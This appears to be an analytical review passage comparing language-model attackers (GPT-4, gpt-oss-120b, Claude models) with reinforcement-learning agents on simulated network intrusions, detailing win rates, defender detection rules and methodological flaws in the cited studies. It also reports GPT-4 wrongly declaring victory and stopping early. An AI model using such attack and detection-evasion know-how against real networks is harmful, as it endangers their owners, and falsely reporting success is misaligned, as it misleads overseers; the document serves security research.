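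The agent chooses an action using these labels, and the program translates the action back into real addresses. This is easy when B is the only unknown machine. If several machines fit the same label, the program typically picks one at random. The agent can then learn which kind of machine to investigate, but not which specific one.

The program also removes moves its designers consider pointless. It doesn't offer actions the agent has already tried, routes the attacker knows are blocked, or attacks on machines the attacker already controls. In our example, it would remove the repeated scan, leaving two moves. An ordinary Q-learning agent has to learn from experience that repeating the scan is wasteful.

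Under its modified rewards, this agent earns 1,000 points for success and loses 100 points for any move that leaves the state unchanged. Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge that the translation program can be considered an expert system, a program that applies rules based on human knowledge. If conceptual Q-learning does better than the other trained agents, the labels may be only part of the reason, because the filters and rewards also contain a good deal of advice about how to attack a network.

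### Learning on the new network

Meta-learning is meant to speed up the learning an agent still has to do on each new network. The agent trains on several networks to find starting parameters that a little practice can turn into a good policy for any of them. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) illustrates the idea with sine waves of different heights and positions. The average of all the waves is a flat line, so a model trained to fit them all at once learns to predict zero. A meta-learned model also starts by predicting roughly zero, but it can closely match a new wave after practising on ten points from it.

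Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It has two loops. If θ stands for the starting parameters and Lᵢ for the loss on task i, which measures how badly the model does, the inner loop practises on each task:

θᵢ′ = θ − α × ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The symbol ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then adjusts the starting parameters to reduce the total loss after practice:

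θ ← θ − β × ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here β is another step size, Σ adds up the losses on all the tasks, and the gradient is again with respect to θ.

A model with one parameter and one task shows how MAML's two loops differ. Let the loss be (θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4, and let θ start at 0 with both step sizes at 0.1. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) = −8, so one practice step moves θ to 0.8, where the gradient is −6.4. The outer loop then adjusts the starting point. Moving the starting point by 1 moves the practised value by only 0.8, so the outer loop's gradient is −6.4 × 0.8 = −5.12, and the new starting point is 0.512. In a neural network, the equivalent of this factor of 0.8 involves second derivatives, which add computation to each update.

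Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, avoids that calculation. It trains on a task and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the trained ones. In the example, moving a tenth of the way from 0 to 0.8 gives a new starting point of 0.08. Reptile needs several training steps per task, because with only one it would amount to ordinary training on all the tasks at once, which fails on the sine waves.

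In the NetSecGame experiments, the MAML and Reptile agents use much the same 12 numbers per move as the DQN agent, but they produce probabilities instead of estimates of future reward. The neural network scores each valid move, and the agent converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a move at random. If the network scored the search for services at 2, the search for data at 1 and the repeated scan at 0, the standard conversion would give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

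The MAML agent trained on five networks for 100,000 episodes in total. It then practised on the test network for 150 episodes, in three rounds of 50 with an update after each, before Lukáš and colleagues froze its parameters and began scoring. They suggest that such agents would suit an attacker who expects many similar victims but only a short time in each. However, at up to 100 moves per episode, practice could take up to 15,000 moves on the victim's network before the real attack began, and the agent also needs to start again after each attempt. A real intruder could rarely do this except on a copy of the network.

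### What each agent is given

These agents differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Lukáš and colleagues make the same point and say they are comparing complete designs. They also tested a hybrid in which smaller trained models replace ReAct's second call.

The ratings of how much computation each decision takes are rough judgments, not measurements, but the models differ greatly in size. The MAML agent's neural network has layers of 12, 64, 64 and 5 units, or about 5,300 parameters. The ReAct attacker calls a model with roughly 120 billion parameters twice per move.

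| Agent | Pretrained model | Hand-built help | Valid actions | Learning on the test network | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | Chooses only from valid moves | None | Low |
| DQN | None | 12 numbers describing each move | Scores only valid moves, with repeated scans removed | None | Low |
| DDQN | Text-embedding model | Extra rewards and penalties | Gets the full list of actions, and which are valid at each step | None | Medium |
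| Conceptual Q-learning | None | Role labels, filters and changed rewards | Chooses from valid moves that pass the filters | None | Low to medium |
| MAML | None | 12 numbers describing each move | Scores only valid moves | 150 practice episodes | Medium to high |
| Reptile | None | 12 numbers describing each move | Scores only valid moves | Practice episodes, as for MAML | Medium |
| ReAct | Large language model | Written rules, example actions and a ten-action memory | Told to choose valid moves, but can propose invalid ones | None | High |

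## Which kind of attacker wins when both play the same network?

Rigaki and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of prompted language models and trained agents as network attackers in the paper that introduced NetSecGame (preprint August 2023, final version 2024). On networks without a defender, GPT-4 won every episode with no practice, while a Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes won 59% to 67%. The trained agent did better than GPT-4 on the larger network when a defender was present. The models are long out of date, so the reasons each attacker won or lost matter more than their scores.

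The experiments used two networks, each with five servers. The "small" network had one office computer and the "full" network had five, as in the 2026 experiments. The attacker again had to steal a particular item of data, which changed from episode to episode. Valid moves always worked. Rigaki and colleagues estimated in the preprint that the small network had up to 2.7 × 10¹⁴ possible states and the full one up to 2.3 × 10²².

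### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The researchers first tried three ways of prompting the two language models on the small network, without a defender and with a limit of 60 moves. They ran each combination of model and prompt for 30 episodes.

| Design | GPT-3.5 win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0% | 100% of completed episodes |
| Single prompt, with more random output after repeated moves | 27% | 43% |
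| ReAct | 33% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 failed mostly because it repeated moves, even though the prompt included its recent moves and an instruction not to repeat them. A repeated move leaves the description of the state unchanged, so the model's next prompt is almost the same. Weaker models, including GPT-3, also proposed moves involving things not in the description, such as copying data that did not exist.

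GPT-3.5 could find an efficient route as long as it didn't get stuck. With ReAct, it won 10 of its 30 episodes and had an average return of −13.3. If each of the 20 losses scored −60, the wins must have averaged about 80 points, or about 20 moves each. GPT-4 averaged about 17 moves.

The more random design also gave the model separate lists of its repeated and unrepeated moves, so randomness may not be the only reason GPT-4 did so badly with it. GPT-3.5 won eight episodes with this design and ten with ReAct, a difference too small to show which design suited it better.

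GPT-4 scored 100% with a single prompt, but OpenAI's usage limits stopped two of the 30 runs shortly before the 60th move. If both would have failed, the true score was 93%. GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5. Rigaki and colleagues chose GPT-4 with ReAct for the comparison with other attackers because it needed fewer moves.

### Without a defender

Besides Q-learning, the comparison with GPT-4 included two attackers that picked valid moves at random, one of which never repeated a move. The table shows the win rates with a limit of 60 moves.

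| Network | Defender | Random | Random without repeats | Q-learning | GPT-4 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 13% | 55% | 67% | 100% |
| Full | No | 19% | 41% | 59% | 100% |
| Small | Yes | 3% | 16% | 78% | 83% |
| Full | Yes | 2% | 10% | 71% | 50% |

GPT-4's lead on the undefended networks is too large to be luck. For 30 wins in 30 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate starts at about 88%, far above Q-learning's scores.

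Some of GPT-4's lead may come from its prompt. On the small network, never repeating a move raised the random attacker's win rate from 13% to 55%, about 12 points below Q-learning's. GPT-4's prompt included the same rule, along with advice to exploit any service it found and search every machine it controlled. Q-learning had to learn all this by trial and error. But the model also had to be good enough to follow the advice. GPT-3.5 had the same instructions and won only 33% of its episodes with ReAct, fewer than the random attacker that never repeated a move.

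Q-learning had an advantage of its own. The researchers changed the network and machine addresses between episodes for the language models but kept them fixed for Q-learning, because the Q-learning agent could not yet "deal with moving targets". This detail, which is in the preprint but not in the published paper, makes GPT-4's lead more impressive. In *Hackphyr* (2024), three of the same researchers, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, make the broader claim that a trained agent needs retraining for even a slightly different network. Lukáš and colleagues tested this claim in 2026 by changing the addresses.

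Even with fixed addresses, Q-learning probably had too little training, because it learns each state separately. In 50,000 episodes of at most 100 moves each, it could visit at most 5 million states, a tiny fraction of the possible total.

Its published scores without a defender also contain an error. On the full network, Q-learning supposedly won 58.74% of its episodes and averaged a return of 48. But each lost episode would have subtracted 60 points, so the average could not exceed 58.74 − 0.4126 × 60 ≈ 34, even if every win had taken no moves. Either the win rate or the return must be wrong, or they come from different runs. The scores with a defender do not have this problem.

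Eight people played the small network without a defender, 22 times in total. They must have won every time, because their average return was exactly 100 minus their average of 17.68 moves. GPT-4 took about 17 moves, so it was roughly as efficient. The published paper calls the players experts, but the preprint says they had "varying degrees of security background knowledge". They could also learn from one game to the next, while GPT-4 started afresh each time. For example, some players realized that a certain service showed they had found the right part of the network. Rigaki and colleagues describe the test as informal, and it is too small to show how the model would compare with professional penetration testers.

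### With a defender

NetSecGame's built-in defender follows fixed rules with an element of chance. It does not learn or adapt, unlike the language-model defenders in some later work. It sees every move and looks for suspicious patterns, as a company's security team might if it could monitor the whole network. If the defender detects the attacker, the attacker loses, even if the same move would have completed the theft.

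Stratosphere IPS's *Global Defender*, part of the game's documentation, describes the rules for the current version, in which the defender is off by default. When on, the defender checks the attacker's last five moves, starting with the fifth move of the episode. If at least two of the five are network scans, the latest scan has a 5% chance of being detected. The same rule applies to searches for services and exploits, with chances of 7.5% and 10%. An exploit can also trigger a check if the attacker has tried an identical one before. The 2024 experiments may have used different values. In the preprint's version, the defender always detected an attacker who repeated an identical exploit or data search too often.

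Under the current rules, a thorough attacker runs a high risk of detection. Suppose that, partway through an episode, it looks for services on nine machines in a row. The first search is safe if the attacker has not searched recently, but each of the other eight has a 7.5% chance of detection. The probability of completing all nine undetected is 0.925⁸, or about 54%. With only five machines to search, it would be 0.925⁴, or about 73%.

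GPT-4 sometimes behaved this way, looking for services on all the machines it knew of before attacking any. On the small network, it won 25 episodes and the defender caught it in the other five. On the full network, which has more machines to search, it won 15, was caught in 13, and ran out of moves in two. Raising the limit from 60 moves to 100 did not change its win rate there. The prompt had no instruction to avoid detection, and GPT-4 could not learn from being caught.

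On the full network with a defender, Q-learning won 71% of its episodes and GPT-4 won 15 of 30, or 50%. The confidence interval for GPT-4's win rate is about 31% to 69%, so Q-learning was probably better. On the small network, GPT-4's 25 wins give an interval of 65% to 94%. Q-learning's 78% is well inside that range, so neither attacker was clearly ahead.

Surprisingly, Q-learning won more often with a defender than without one on both networks. The defender can only end episodes early, which could not have helped an agent with a fixed policy, so the agent must have learned a better policy by training against the defender. Rigaki and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid repeating moves. This makes sense, because an agent normally loses one point for a wasted move, but if it gets caught, it loses another 50 and can no longer win.

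If Q-learning had used that policy on the undefended networks, it should have won at least 78% of its episodes on the small one and 71% on the full one. Its actual scores of 67% and 59% therefore understate what the method could do, although GPT-4 would still have been ahead by a smaller margin.

Q-learning succeeded against the defender because it could learn from thousands of failed attempts, while the defender never changed its rules or strengthened the network in response. Real attackers rarely get that kind of practice. An intruder with only one attempt at a company would be in a position more like GPT-4's.

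The published detection rates are less reliable than the win rates. Rigaki and colleagues report that the random attacker that avoided repeats had the lowest detection rate on the small network, at 15.81%. But adding the defender cut that attacker's win rate by more than 38 percentage points. A random attacker doesn't change its behaviour when a defender is present, so the defender must have caught it in at least 38% of episodes.

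*Prompt. Exploit. Repeat* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, claims a clearer victory for language models. Its abstract reports success rates of up to 53.3% "in the most challenging defended scenarios" and says the language-model agents outperformed conventional reinforcement learning. The group's blog post, *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity* (Stratosphere IPS), repeats both claims.

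If the new score also comes from 30 episodes, 53.3% is 16 wins, one more than before and still well below Q-learning's earlier 71%. Neither the abstract nor the blog post gives a new score for Q-learning. The claim does not fit the original results for the full network with a defender, where Q-learning won more often. It could still be true if the researchers tested Q-learning under harder conditions the second time, or if they were referring to the undefended networks.

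### A second simulator

GPT-4 and a trained DQN agent both won every time on CyberBattleSim's chain network, but the DQN agent needed fewer moves. It averaged 22.3 moves over ten episodes, compared with 31 for GPT-4. Random attackers needed more than 1,000.

The DQN agent had trained for only 50 episodes of up to 100 moves, but more training could hardly have improved on its 22.3 moves when the minimum was 22. Its quick success suggests that the network is easy to learn. The attacker finds a password on one machine, uses it to enter the next, and repeats much the same steps until it reaches the end. These results don't show how either attacker would do on a network without such a regular pattern.

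GPT-4's perfect score also depended on a hint. In early trials, the model sometimes found every machine except the last, then reported that it had won and refused to continue. To keep it searching, the researchers falsely told it that the network contained more than 20 computers. The model chose all its own moves in the final test, but an attacker on an unfamiliar network would not have hints drawn from earlier failed attempts.

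Later models did well on the chain network with a simpler scaffold. In *DefenderBench*, Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models on CyberBattleSim, with five runs for each and a limit of 100 moves. Their "winning rate" is the average share of machines taken over, including the attacker's starting machine, so an attacker that took over half of the network in every run but never completed it would score 50%.

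| Attacker | Chain network | Less regular network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 again did no better than chance. It took over 17% of the 12-machine chain, which is the starting machine and one more. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, took over the whole chain in 26.5 moves on average, about half as many as the Claude models needed. But on the less regular network it took over only a third of the machines, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over all of them in an average of 75 moves.

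Zhang and colleagues also asked some models to think step by step before choosing a move. Averaged over the two networks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 56% to 73% and GPT-3.5's from 17% to 26%, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 61% to 45%. As in NetSecGame, whether step-by-step reasoning helped depended on the model. The study did not include an agent trained with reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether the newer models had overtaken such agents.

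### Attack programs written in advance

A language model can also write a complete attack program and take no part in the attack. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues, 2026) compared three such programs with a reinforcement-learning agent on six small networks in NASim, another abstract simulator. One network came with the simulator, and a language model generated the other five.

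Each program ran 1,000 times on every network. The first examined each machine methodically before attacking and succeeded in 80.0% of its runs. The second followed the stages of the Cyber Kill Chain and succeeded in 94.5%. The third went straight for the most valuable machines and succeeded in 80.9%. The trained agent used Double Q-learning, a relative of DDQN that keeps two sets of values, and trained for 15 to 29 minutes per network. It succeeded on two of the six networks.

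Even with 6,000 runs per program, the comparison is much less precise than it looks. Kampakis and colleagues list only one success or failure per network for the trained agent, and a second training run might have turned out differently. Running each program repeatedly measures how much its success depends on chance, but not whether the model would write an equally good program if asked again. All 333 of the second program's failures happened on one network, which suggests that the choice of networks matters more than the number of runs.

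The attackers also had different information. The language model received the full network configuration, including the firewall rules, each machine's weaknesses and which machines were the targets. The second program also started from machines the attacker already controlled. Double Q-learning had to find a successful route by trial and error. The language model's task was therefore closer to that of the older attack planners, which also needed a detailed description of the target, than to GPT-4's task in NetSecGame.

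It is also unclear how the programs' success was judged. The prompt asked the language model for code that would emulate the network and report whether it had been compromised. Kampakis and colleagues write that their learning agent interacted directly with NASim, but they do not say whether NASim checked the programs' reports. If it did not, an attack could have counted as successful only because the program's copy of the rules contained a mistake.

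The published configuration for the first generated network gives some reason to worry about this. It marks two machines as targets. One runs Linux, but the only weakness in the file that gives an attacker administrator powers works on Windows. If winning required those powers on both targets, no attacker could have won, including the trained agent. Yet the second program supposedly succeeded in all 1,000 runs there.

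Kampakis and colleagues also report that the programs were about 25,000 to 50,000 times faster than reinforcement learning. They compared the time to run a finished program, a few hundredths of a second, with the time to train an agent, and left out the time the language model spent writing the program. A trained agent can also act quickly, so a fairer comparison would set writing time against training time and then compare the finished attackers separately.

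Kampakis and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mainly check whether the code runs and whether an attacker can reach the targets in an emulated network. The results suggest that a language model can turn a complete description of a small network into a plausible attack plan, which could help defenders check a design for weak points. But the results can't show that a language model would beat a trained agent given the same information, because the study never tested two kinds of attacker under the same conditions.

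## Which kind of attacker still works when the network's addresses change?

In the March 2026 NetSecGame experiments, most of the trained agents did no better than an attacker choosing moves at random when a familiar network was given new addresses. The best trained agent won about two thirds of its episodes, while a prompted language model that had not trained on the network won 95%. Lukáš and colleagues conclude that even a cosmetic change can break agents that have memorised addresses. The language model's lead is too large to be luck, but the evidence that the new addresses caused the other agents' failures is weaker than it first appears.

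A machine's address is a label that other machines use to find it, and companies routinely change addresses when they reorganise their networks. A human attacker would hardly care, because they want the machine that holds the database, whatever its address. Lukáš and colleagues compare the problem of changing addresses to training a robot in a red room with a red fruit, then putting it in a blue room with an orange fruit, where it may fail.

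### Six versions of one network

The researchers made six versions of the company network, with the same machines, services, firewall rules and rewards but different addresses. Addresses in the first version began with 192.168.1, for example, and those in the second began with 10.7.43. The trained agents practised on five versions and met the sixth, the held-out network, only in the test, although MAML and Reptile could practise on it before scoring began.

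The researchers had not trained the ReAct attacker's language model on any of the six networks, so the held-out network was as unfamiliar to it as the other five. Its score there measures how well it attacks an unfamiliar network, while the trained agents' scores measure how much of what they learned still works when the addresses change.

| Attacker | Win rate | Average moves per episode | Average moves per win | Training episodes |
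|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 95.1% | 31.2 | 27.8 | None |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 65.5% | 67.2 | 49.9 | 331,000 |
| MAML | 40.0% | 84.8 | 62.0 | 100,000, plus 150 on the held-out network |
| Random | 6.0% | 98.5 | Not reported | None |
| DQN with two replay memories | 3.1% | 97.8 | 15.3 | 5,000 |
| Reptile | 2.8% | 98.9 | 58.4 | 100,000, plus practice on the held-out network |
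| DQN with one replay memory | 2.1% | 99.0 | 10.3 | 5,000 |
| DDQN | 0% | 100 | No wins | Not reported |

ReAct also needed the fewest moves overall. The hybrid of ReAct and smaller trained models won 51.6%.

Lukáš and colleagues suggest using a language model when the attacker knows nothing about the target, conceptual Q-learning when it can train on a similar network, and meta-learning when it can train on several related ones. The results don't really support the last suggestion. All the trained agents had several related networks to train on, and conceptual Q-learning, without any practice on the held-out network, won far more often than MAML. MAML's main advantage was that it needed less than a third as many training episodes.

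### What "95 ± 22" means

The published table gives ReAct's win rate as 95 ± 22, and Lukáš and colleagues take the large second number as a sign that the attacker is sensitive to chance. It is just the spread of single win-or-lose results. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and a share p of the results are wins, their standard deviation is

√(p × (1 − p)) = √(0.951 × 0.049) ≈ 0.22.

The standard deviation is 22 points for any attacker that wins 95% of its episodes, however consistent it is. The standard error of the win rate is much smaller, about 1.3 points (22 divided by the square root of the 263 episodes), which fits the confidence interval of 92% to 97%.

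The same table lists the hybrid attacker at 51.6 ± 3.16, but the 3.16 is a standard error and would be 50 on the scale used for ReAct, so it doesn't show that the hybrid attacker is steadier. The table also gives conceptual Q-learning a spread of 4.7 points over 100 repeats of the test. If each repeat had 100 episodes, chance alone would produce almost exactly that spread. All the repeats used one finished policy, so they don't test whether a second training run would have worked as well.

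The five training networks provide better evidence that ReAct's results vary. Lukáš and colleagues ran ReAct on them to collect examples for training the hybrid, and they describe its performance there as substantially variable. It won 142 episodes on the first version and 199 on the fifth. On the first version, 30% of the moves that made progress came from episodes it lost, compared with less than 1% on the fifth. In the episodes it won, it averaged about 19 such moves on the fourth version and 9 on the fifth.

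If the versions differed only in their addresses, a perfectly consistent attacker would have done about equally well on all of them. The scores may have varied because new addresses change the wording and order of the lists in the prompt, which can affect what a language model chooses. Lukáš and colleagues suggest a similar reason why ReAct's wins came at different times on familiar and held-out networks. The interval of 92% to 97% covers only one version, and the attacker might have scored noticeably lower on another.

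### What the attackers did, move by move

A win rate doesn't show where an attack went wrong, so the researchers also tracked which types of action each attacker chose. For each move number, they calculated the share of unfinished episodes in which the attacker scanned a network, looked for services, exploited a service, searched for data or copied data out. They also plotted how many episodes were still running. If 400 of 500 episodes were still running at move 20, the other 100 had normally ended in a win for the attacker.

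Even the random attacker begins with discovery, because it can't exploit a service or copy data it hasn't found, so early scanning doesn't show that an attacker has learned anything. The important test is whether the attacker moves on from scanning, on the held-out network as well as on a familiar one.

In both cases, ReAct and conceptual Q-learning moved from discovery to exploitation and then to copying data, although conceptual Q-learning kept exploring for longer. MAML did so less consistently. DQN, DDQN and Reptile mostly stayed in discovery on the held-out network until they ran out of moves. Lukáš and colleagues call this "representation collapse", meaning that the agent's description of the situation no longer leads it to sensible moves.

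ReAct, by contrast, got stuck in 12 of its 13 losses, proposing invalid actions until it reached the limit on them. The researchers see this as a problem with carrying out a plan, not with planning. These 12 episodes had already lasted 96 moves on average, so raising that limit would have given the attacker only about four more moves. Preventing wasted moves earlier would probably have helped more. ReAct also repeated itself more in the episodes it lost. The repetition may have caused the losses, but a long, failing episode also gives an attacker more chances to repeat itself.

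Each bar in the charts leaves out episodes that have already ended. By move 60, most of ReAct's episodes were over and only the difficult ones remained, so a bar dominated by discovery at that point would not mean that ReAct usually spent that long exploring.

### Did the new addresses cause the failures?

Changing the addresses should affect DDQN most clearly, because it reads the complete state, including the addresses. Lukáš and colleagues took states from the same network under four address ranges and converted them into the lists of numbers that DDQN takes as input. When plotted, the lists formed four separate clusters, one for each range, so the same situation with new addresses gave DDQN a different input.

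This could explain the paper's reported results, in which DDQN won every episode on the five training networks and none on the held-out one. However, the paper's later discussion of the agent's behaviour puts its win rate on a familiar network at zero. If the results section is right, DDQN had learned a winning policy that failed when the addresses changed. But if the later discussion is right, DDQN had never learned a winning policy, so its score on the held-out network can't show how new addresses affect it.

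DQN won 25% to 35% of its episodes when trained and tested on one network, but only 2% to 3% when trained on five networks and tested on the sixth. This drop is puzzling because none of the 12 numbers DQN uses to describe a move is an address, so changing only the addresses shouldn't affect it much.

The two DQN experiments differ in whether the test addresses are new and in whether the agent trained on one network or five. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers would need to test the agent trained on five networks on one of those five. They may have done so for the behavioural charts, because they write that the DQN agent with one replay memory did worse than random choice on a familiar network and about equally badly on the new one. If that refers to the agent trained on five networks, it was already failing on familiar addresses, and the new ones did little further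 harm.

A more likely cause is that DQN got stuck in loops. By the end of training on one network, when it sometimes picked random moves, it won 48% to 52% of its episodes. When the researchers froze it and removed the random moves, its win rate on the same network fell to between 25% and 35%. Its mix of action types also stopped changing at about move 18.

If DQN searches a server and finds no data, the 12 numbers stay the same, so it will choose the same search again unless a filter or a random move prevents it. Such looping would also explain why DQN could do worse than the random attacker, and why its few wins took only 10 to 15 moves on average.

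Conceptual Q-learning also did worse when the addresses changed, even though it replaces addresses with roles. It reached a 95% win rate in four of its five training runs, and the fifth stopped after 230,000 episodes without reaching that rate. On the held-out network, its win rate was 65.5%. Its labels also include a number to tell similar machines apart. If these numbers follow the order in which the game lists the machines, new addresses could reshuffle them, which would make the agent more dependent on addresses than its designers intended.

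### How strong were the trained agents?

DQN's low scores on its own training network suggest that it was a weak baseline. It trained for 1,000 episodes on each network, or 5,000 in total, whereas Rigaki and colleagues had trained their Q-learning agent for 50,000. It is unclear whether more training would have helped DQN.

Weak baselines are common in this field. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security problems. They looked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. The table shows the pitfalls most relevant to the NetSecGame comparison.

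| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration that the agent had finished learning before training stopped | 42% | 29% |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 58% | 9% |
| Missing details of the training settings | 32% | 36% |
| No mitigation for the agent's incomplete view of its environment | 30% | 30% |
| Gains that may come from the agent's inputs or available actions, not from learning | 23% | 27% |

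The review does not cover the March study or agents that store their values in a table, such as conceptual Q-learning. Only six of the papers it covers concern penetration testing. The review therefore can't show that any particular agent was badly trained, but it is a good reason not to treat one poor DQN result as the best that reinforcement learning can do.

McFadden and colleagues also trained agents to defend a simulated network. Changing a single training setting drastically changed performance, and with two of the four combinations of settings, the agents were still improving after 2.5 million moves. DQN in the March study trained for at most 500,000 moves. The review recommends at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or more. DQN's published win rates are consistent with three runs of 500 test episodes each.

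Reinforcement-learning agents can be brittle, though. McFadden and colleagues trained a defending agent that always moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when they reversed it, where zero is the best possible score. An agent trained on both orders scored −28.4 in the reversed order, so variety in training helped a good deal. Five sets of addresses may have been too few for an agent that reads addresses to learn to ignore them.

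Stronger designs for unfamiliar networks already exist. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) trained an attacker that could transfer to networks with a different structure, and showed that an agent trained in simulation could run against virtual machines. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) represented the network as a graph of connected objects instead of a fixed list of computers. Their agents could defend new networks without retraining. Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not include agents of this kind.

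An agent trained in a different simulator has also done much better in NetSecGame than DQN did. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in a simulator called Cyberwheel and moved it to NetSecGame without retraining. Piplai also worked on the March study. The agent won 47% of its episodes with a translation program that described the state by how far the attack on each machine had progressed. An agent without the program won 13.5%, and a random attacker won 0.2%.

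These win rates aren't directly comparable with those in the March study, because Saika and colleagues allowed only 25 moves per episode. ReAct's wins took 28 moves on average, so many would have come too late under that limit. The translation program also did part of the attacker's work by turning the agent's choice of machine into the next step of the attack. The agent without the program had won only 22% of its episodes in Cyberwheel, so it was a poor attacker even before it was moved. Still, the result suggests that how an agent describes the network can matter at least as much as whether it has trained on that network.

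### What the language model had in its favour

The language model had far more training than any of its opponents. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained it on trillions of tokens of text, mainly about science, coding and general knowledge, using 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The DQN agent started with no knowledge of networks.

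Gpt-oss-120b's training data may have included material about NetSecGame. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, and the game's code and the first paper about it had been public since 2023. Changing the addresses would make memorized addresses useless, but a model could still use memorized information about the rules or the typical layout. There is no evidence that gpt-oss-120b did this, and ordinary knowledge of networks could be enough to explain its success. To rule it out, researchers would need to test the model on a network whose layout has never been published.

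Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed research on language models and security and found five pitfalls that each affected more than 20% of the papers. These included leakage of test material into training data, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and failure to specify exactly which model the researchers used. The March study specifies its model, which is open-weight, but it reports no test of other prompts.

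Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. They compare complete designs, which is a reasonable way to find out which available attacker is most dangerous, because a defender has little reason to care whether an attacker's skill came from pretraining or practice. But the study can't show that reasoning in text is a better way to choose moves than a learned policy, since the language model had so many other advantages.

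### What a fairer test would hold equal

Another study, *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), built both kinds of attacker from a planner, which picks a target area and a tactic, and an executor, which chooses the individual moves. Both parts were trained with reinforcement learning in one group and were language models with no special training for the task in the other. For either kind, an attack succeeded if it disrupted at least one machine. Each attacker played 200 episodes on each of three simulated networks against a trained defender.

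| Network | Best trained attacker | gpt-oss | Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4 | 78.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 33.5% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 19.5% | 55.0% |

The gpt-oss attacker used gpt-oss-120b, the winning model in the March study, as its planner and a smaller model from the same family as its executor. It did much worse than the trained attackers on two of the three networks. Foundation-Sec, a much smaller model specialised in security, did better than gpt-oss on all three networks. DeepHat, a third language model also specialised in security, never succeeded.

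All the attackers could break into a machine, but they got stuck at different points afterwards. On CAGE-4, gpt-oss gained administrator privileges in every episode but caused disruption in only 2%. On the largest network, the trained attackers gained those privileges in at most 3.5% of episodes, while Foundation-Sec did so in 91%. Testing on only one of these networks would have given a misleading idea of which approach is better in general.

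The study ran its trained attackers on the same networks they had trained on, so it doesn't test how they cope with change. Shaikh and colleagues recommend language models for large networks, but the largest network also had no connections between its subnets, so the layout may explain the result as much as the size does. Three versions of the trained attacker, which differed in when they made new plans, succeeded in 51%, 62.5% and 81% of episodes on the 100-machine network. On CAGE-4, scrambling the plans didn't change the trained executor's mix of actions, so some of the variation between versions may come from chance differences in training.

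A fairer version of the NetSecGame test would give every attacker the same information and the same list of valid moves. It would also include a random attacker with the same filters as conceptual Q-learning. In the 2024 experiments, a ban on repeated moves alone roughly doubled the random attacker's win rate on the full network and quadrupled it on the small one. A fourfold increase would raise the random attacker's win rate in the March study from 6% to about 25%. That is well below conceptual Q-learning's 65.5%, so conceptual Q-learning probably did learn something useful, but its filters remove more than repeated moves and may therefore help more than the ban did.

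Each trained agent would need several training runs, and researchers would need to spend about as much effort on its settings as on the language model's prompt. If MAML gets 150 practice episodes on the held-out network, the language model could get 150 too and keep a record of them to consult. Researchers can't practically equalize pretraining, but they can report the tokens, time and money each attack uses, as Lukáš and colleagues recommend.

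The test would also need more than one held-out network. If an attacker fails on one set of addresses in five, a test on a single held-out network has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With ten held-out networks, the chance falls to about 11%. Testing on many networks is now easier because Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* lets researchers reproduce an assignment of addresses by entering a number called a seed. They can therefore run every attacker on the same long list of address assignments.

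## How much do fine-tuning, helper models and simpler actions add?

A language model's score in a simulated attack can change greatly even when the model stays the same. In the most striking case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached valuable data or machines on 3 of 40 test networks when it had to write its own commands, and on 37 when it only had to specify the action to take. Researchers have had more mixed results from training small models on examples of good play and from combining language models with other trained programs.

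### Training a small model on good moves

Rigaki and colleagues built Hackphyr for companies that don't want to send details of their networks to an outside AI provider. They made it by fine-tuning (further training) Zephyr-7b-β, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They estimate that GPT-4 is at least a hundred times larger. Hackphyr uses the same ReAct scaffold and prompts as the first NetSecGame study, so any improvement over plain Zephyr comes from the fine-tuning.

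The training data consisted of about 1,640 questions with answers. Larger models wrote 1,080 about the rules and the current state of the game, and 450 that asked for valid moves in the correct format. The other 113 each showed a situation from one of GPT-4's games on the small network and asked for the best next move. The "correct" answer was the move GPT-4 had made, provided it had changed the state of the game.

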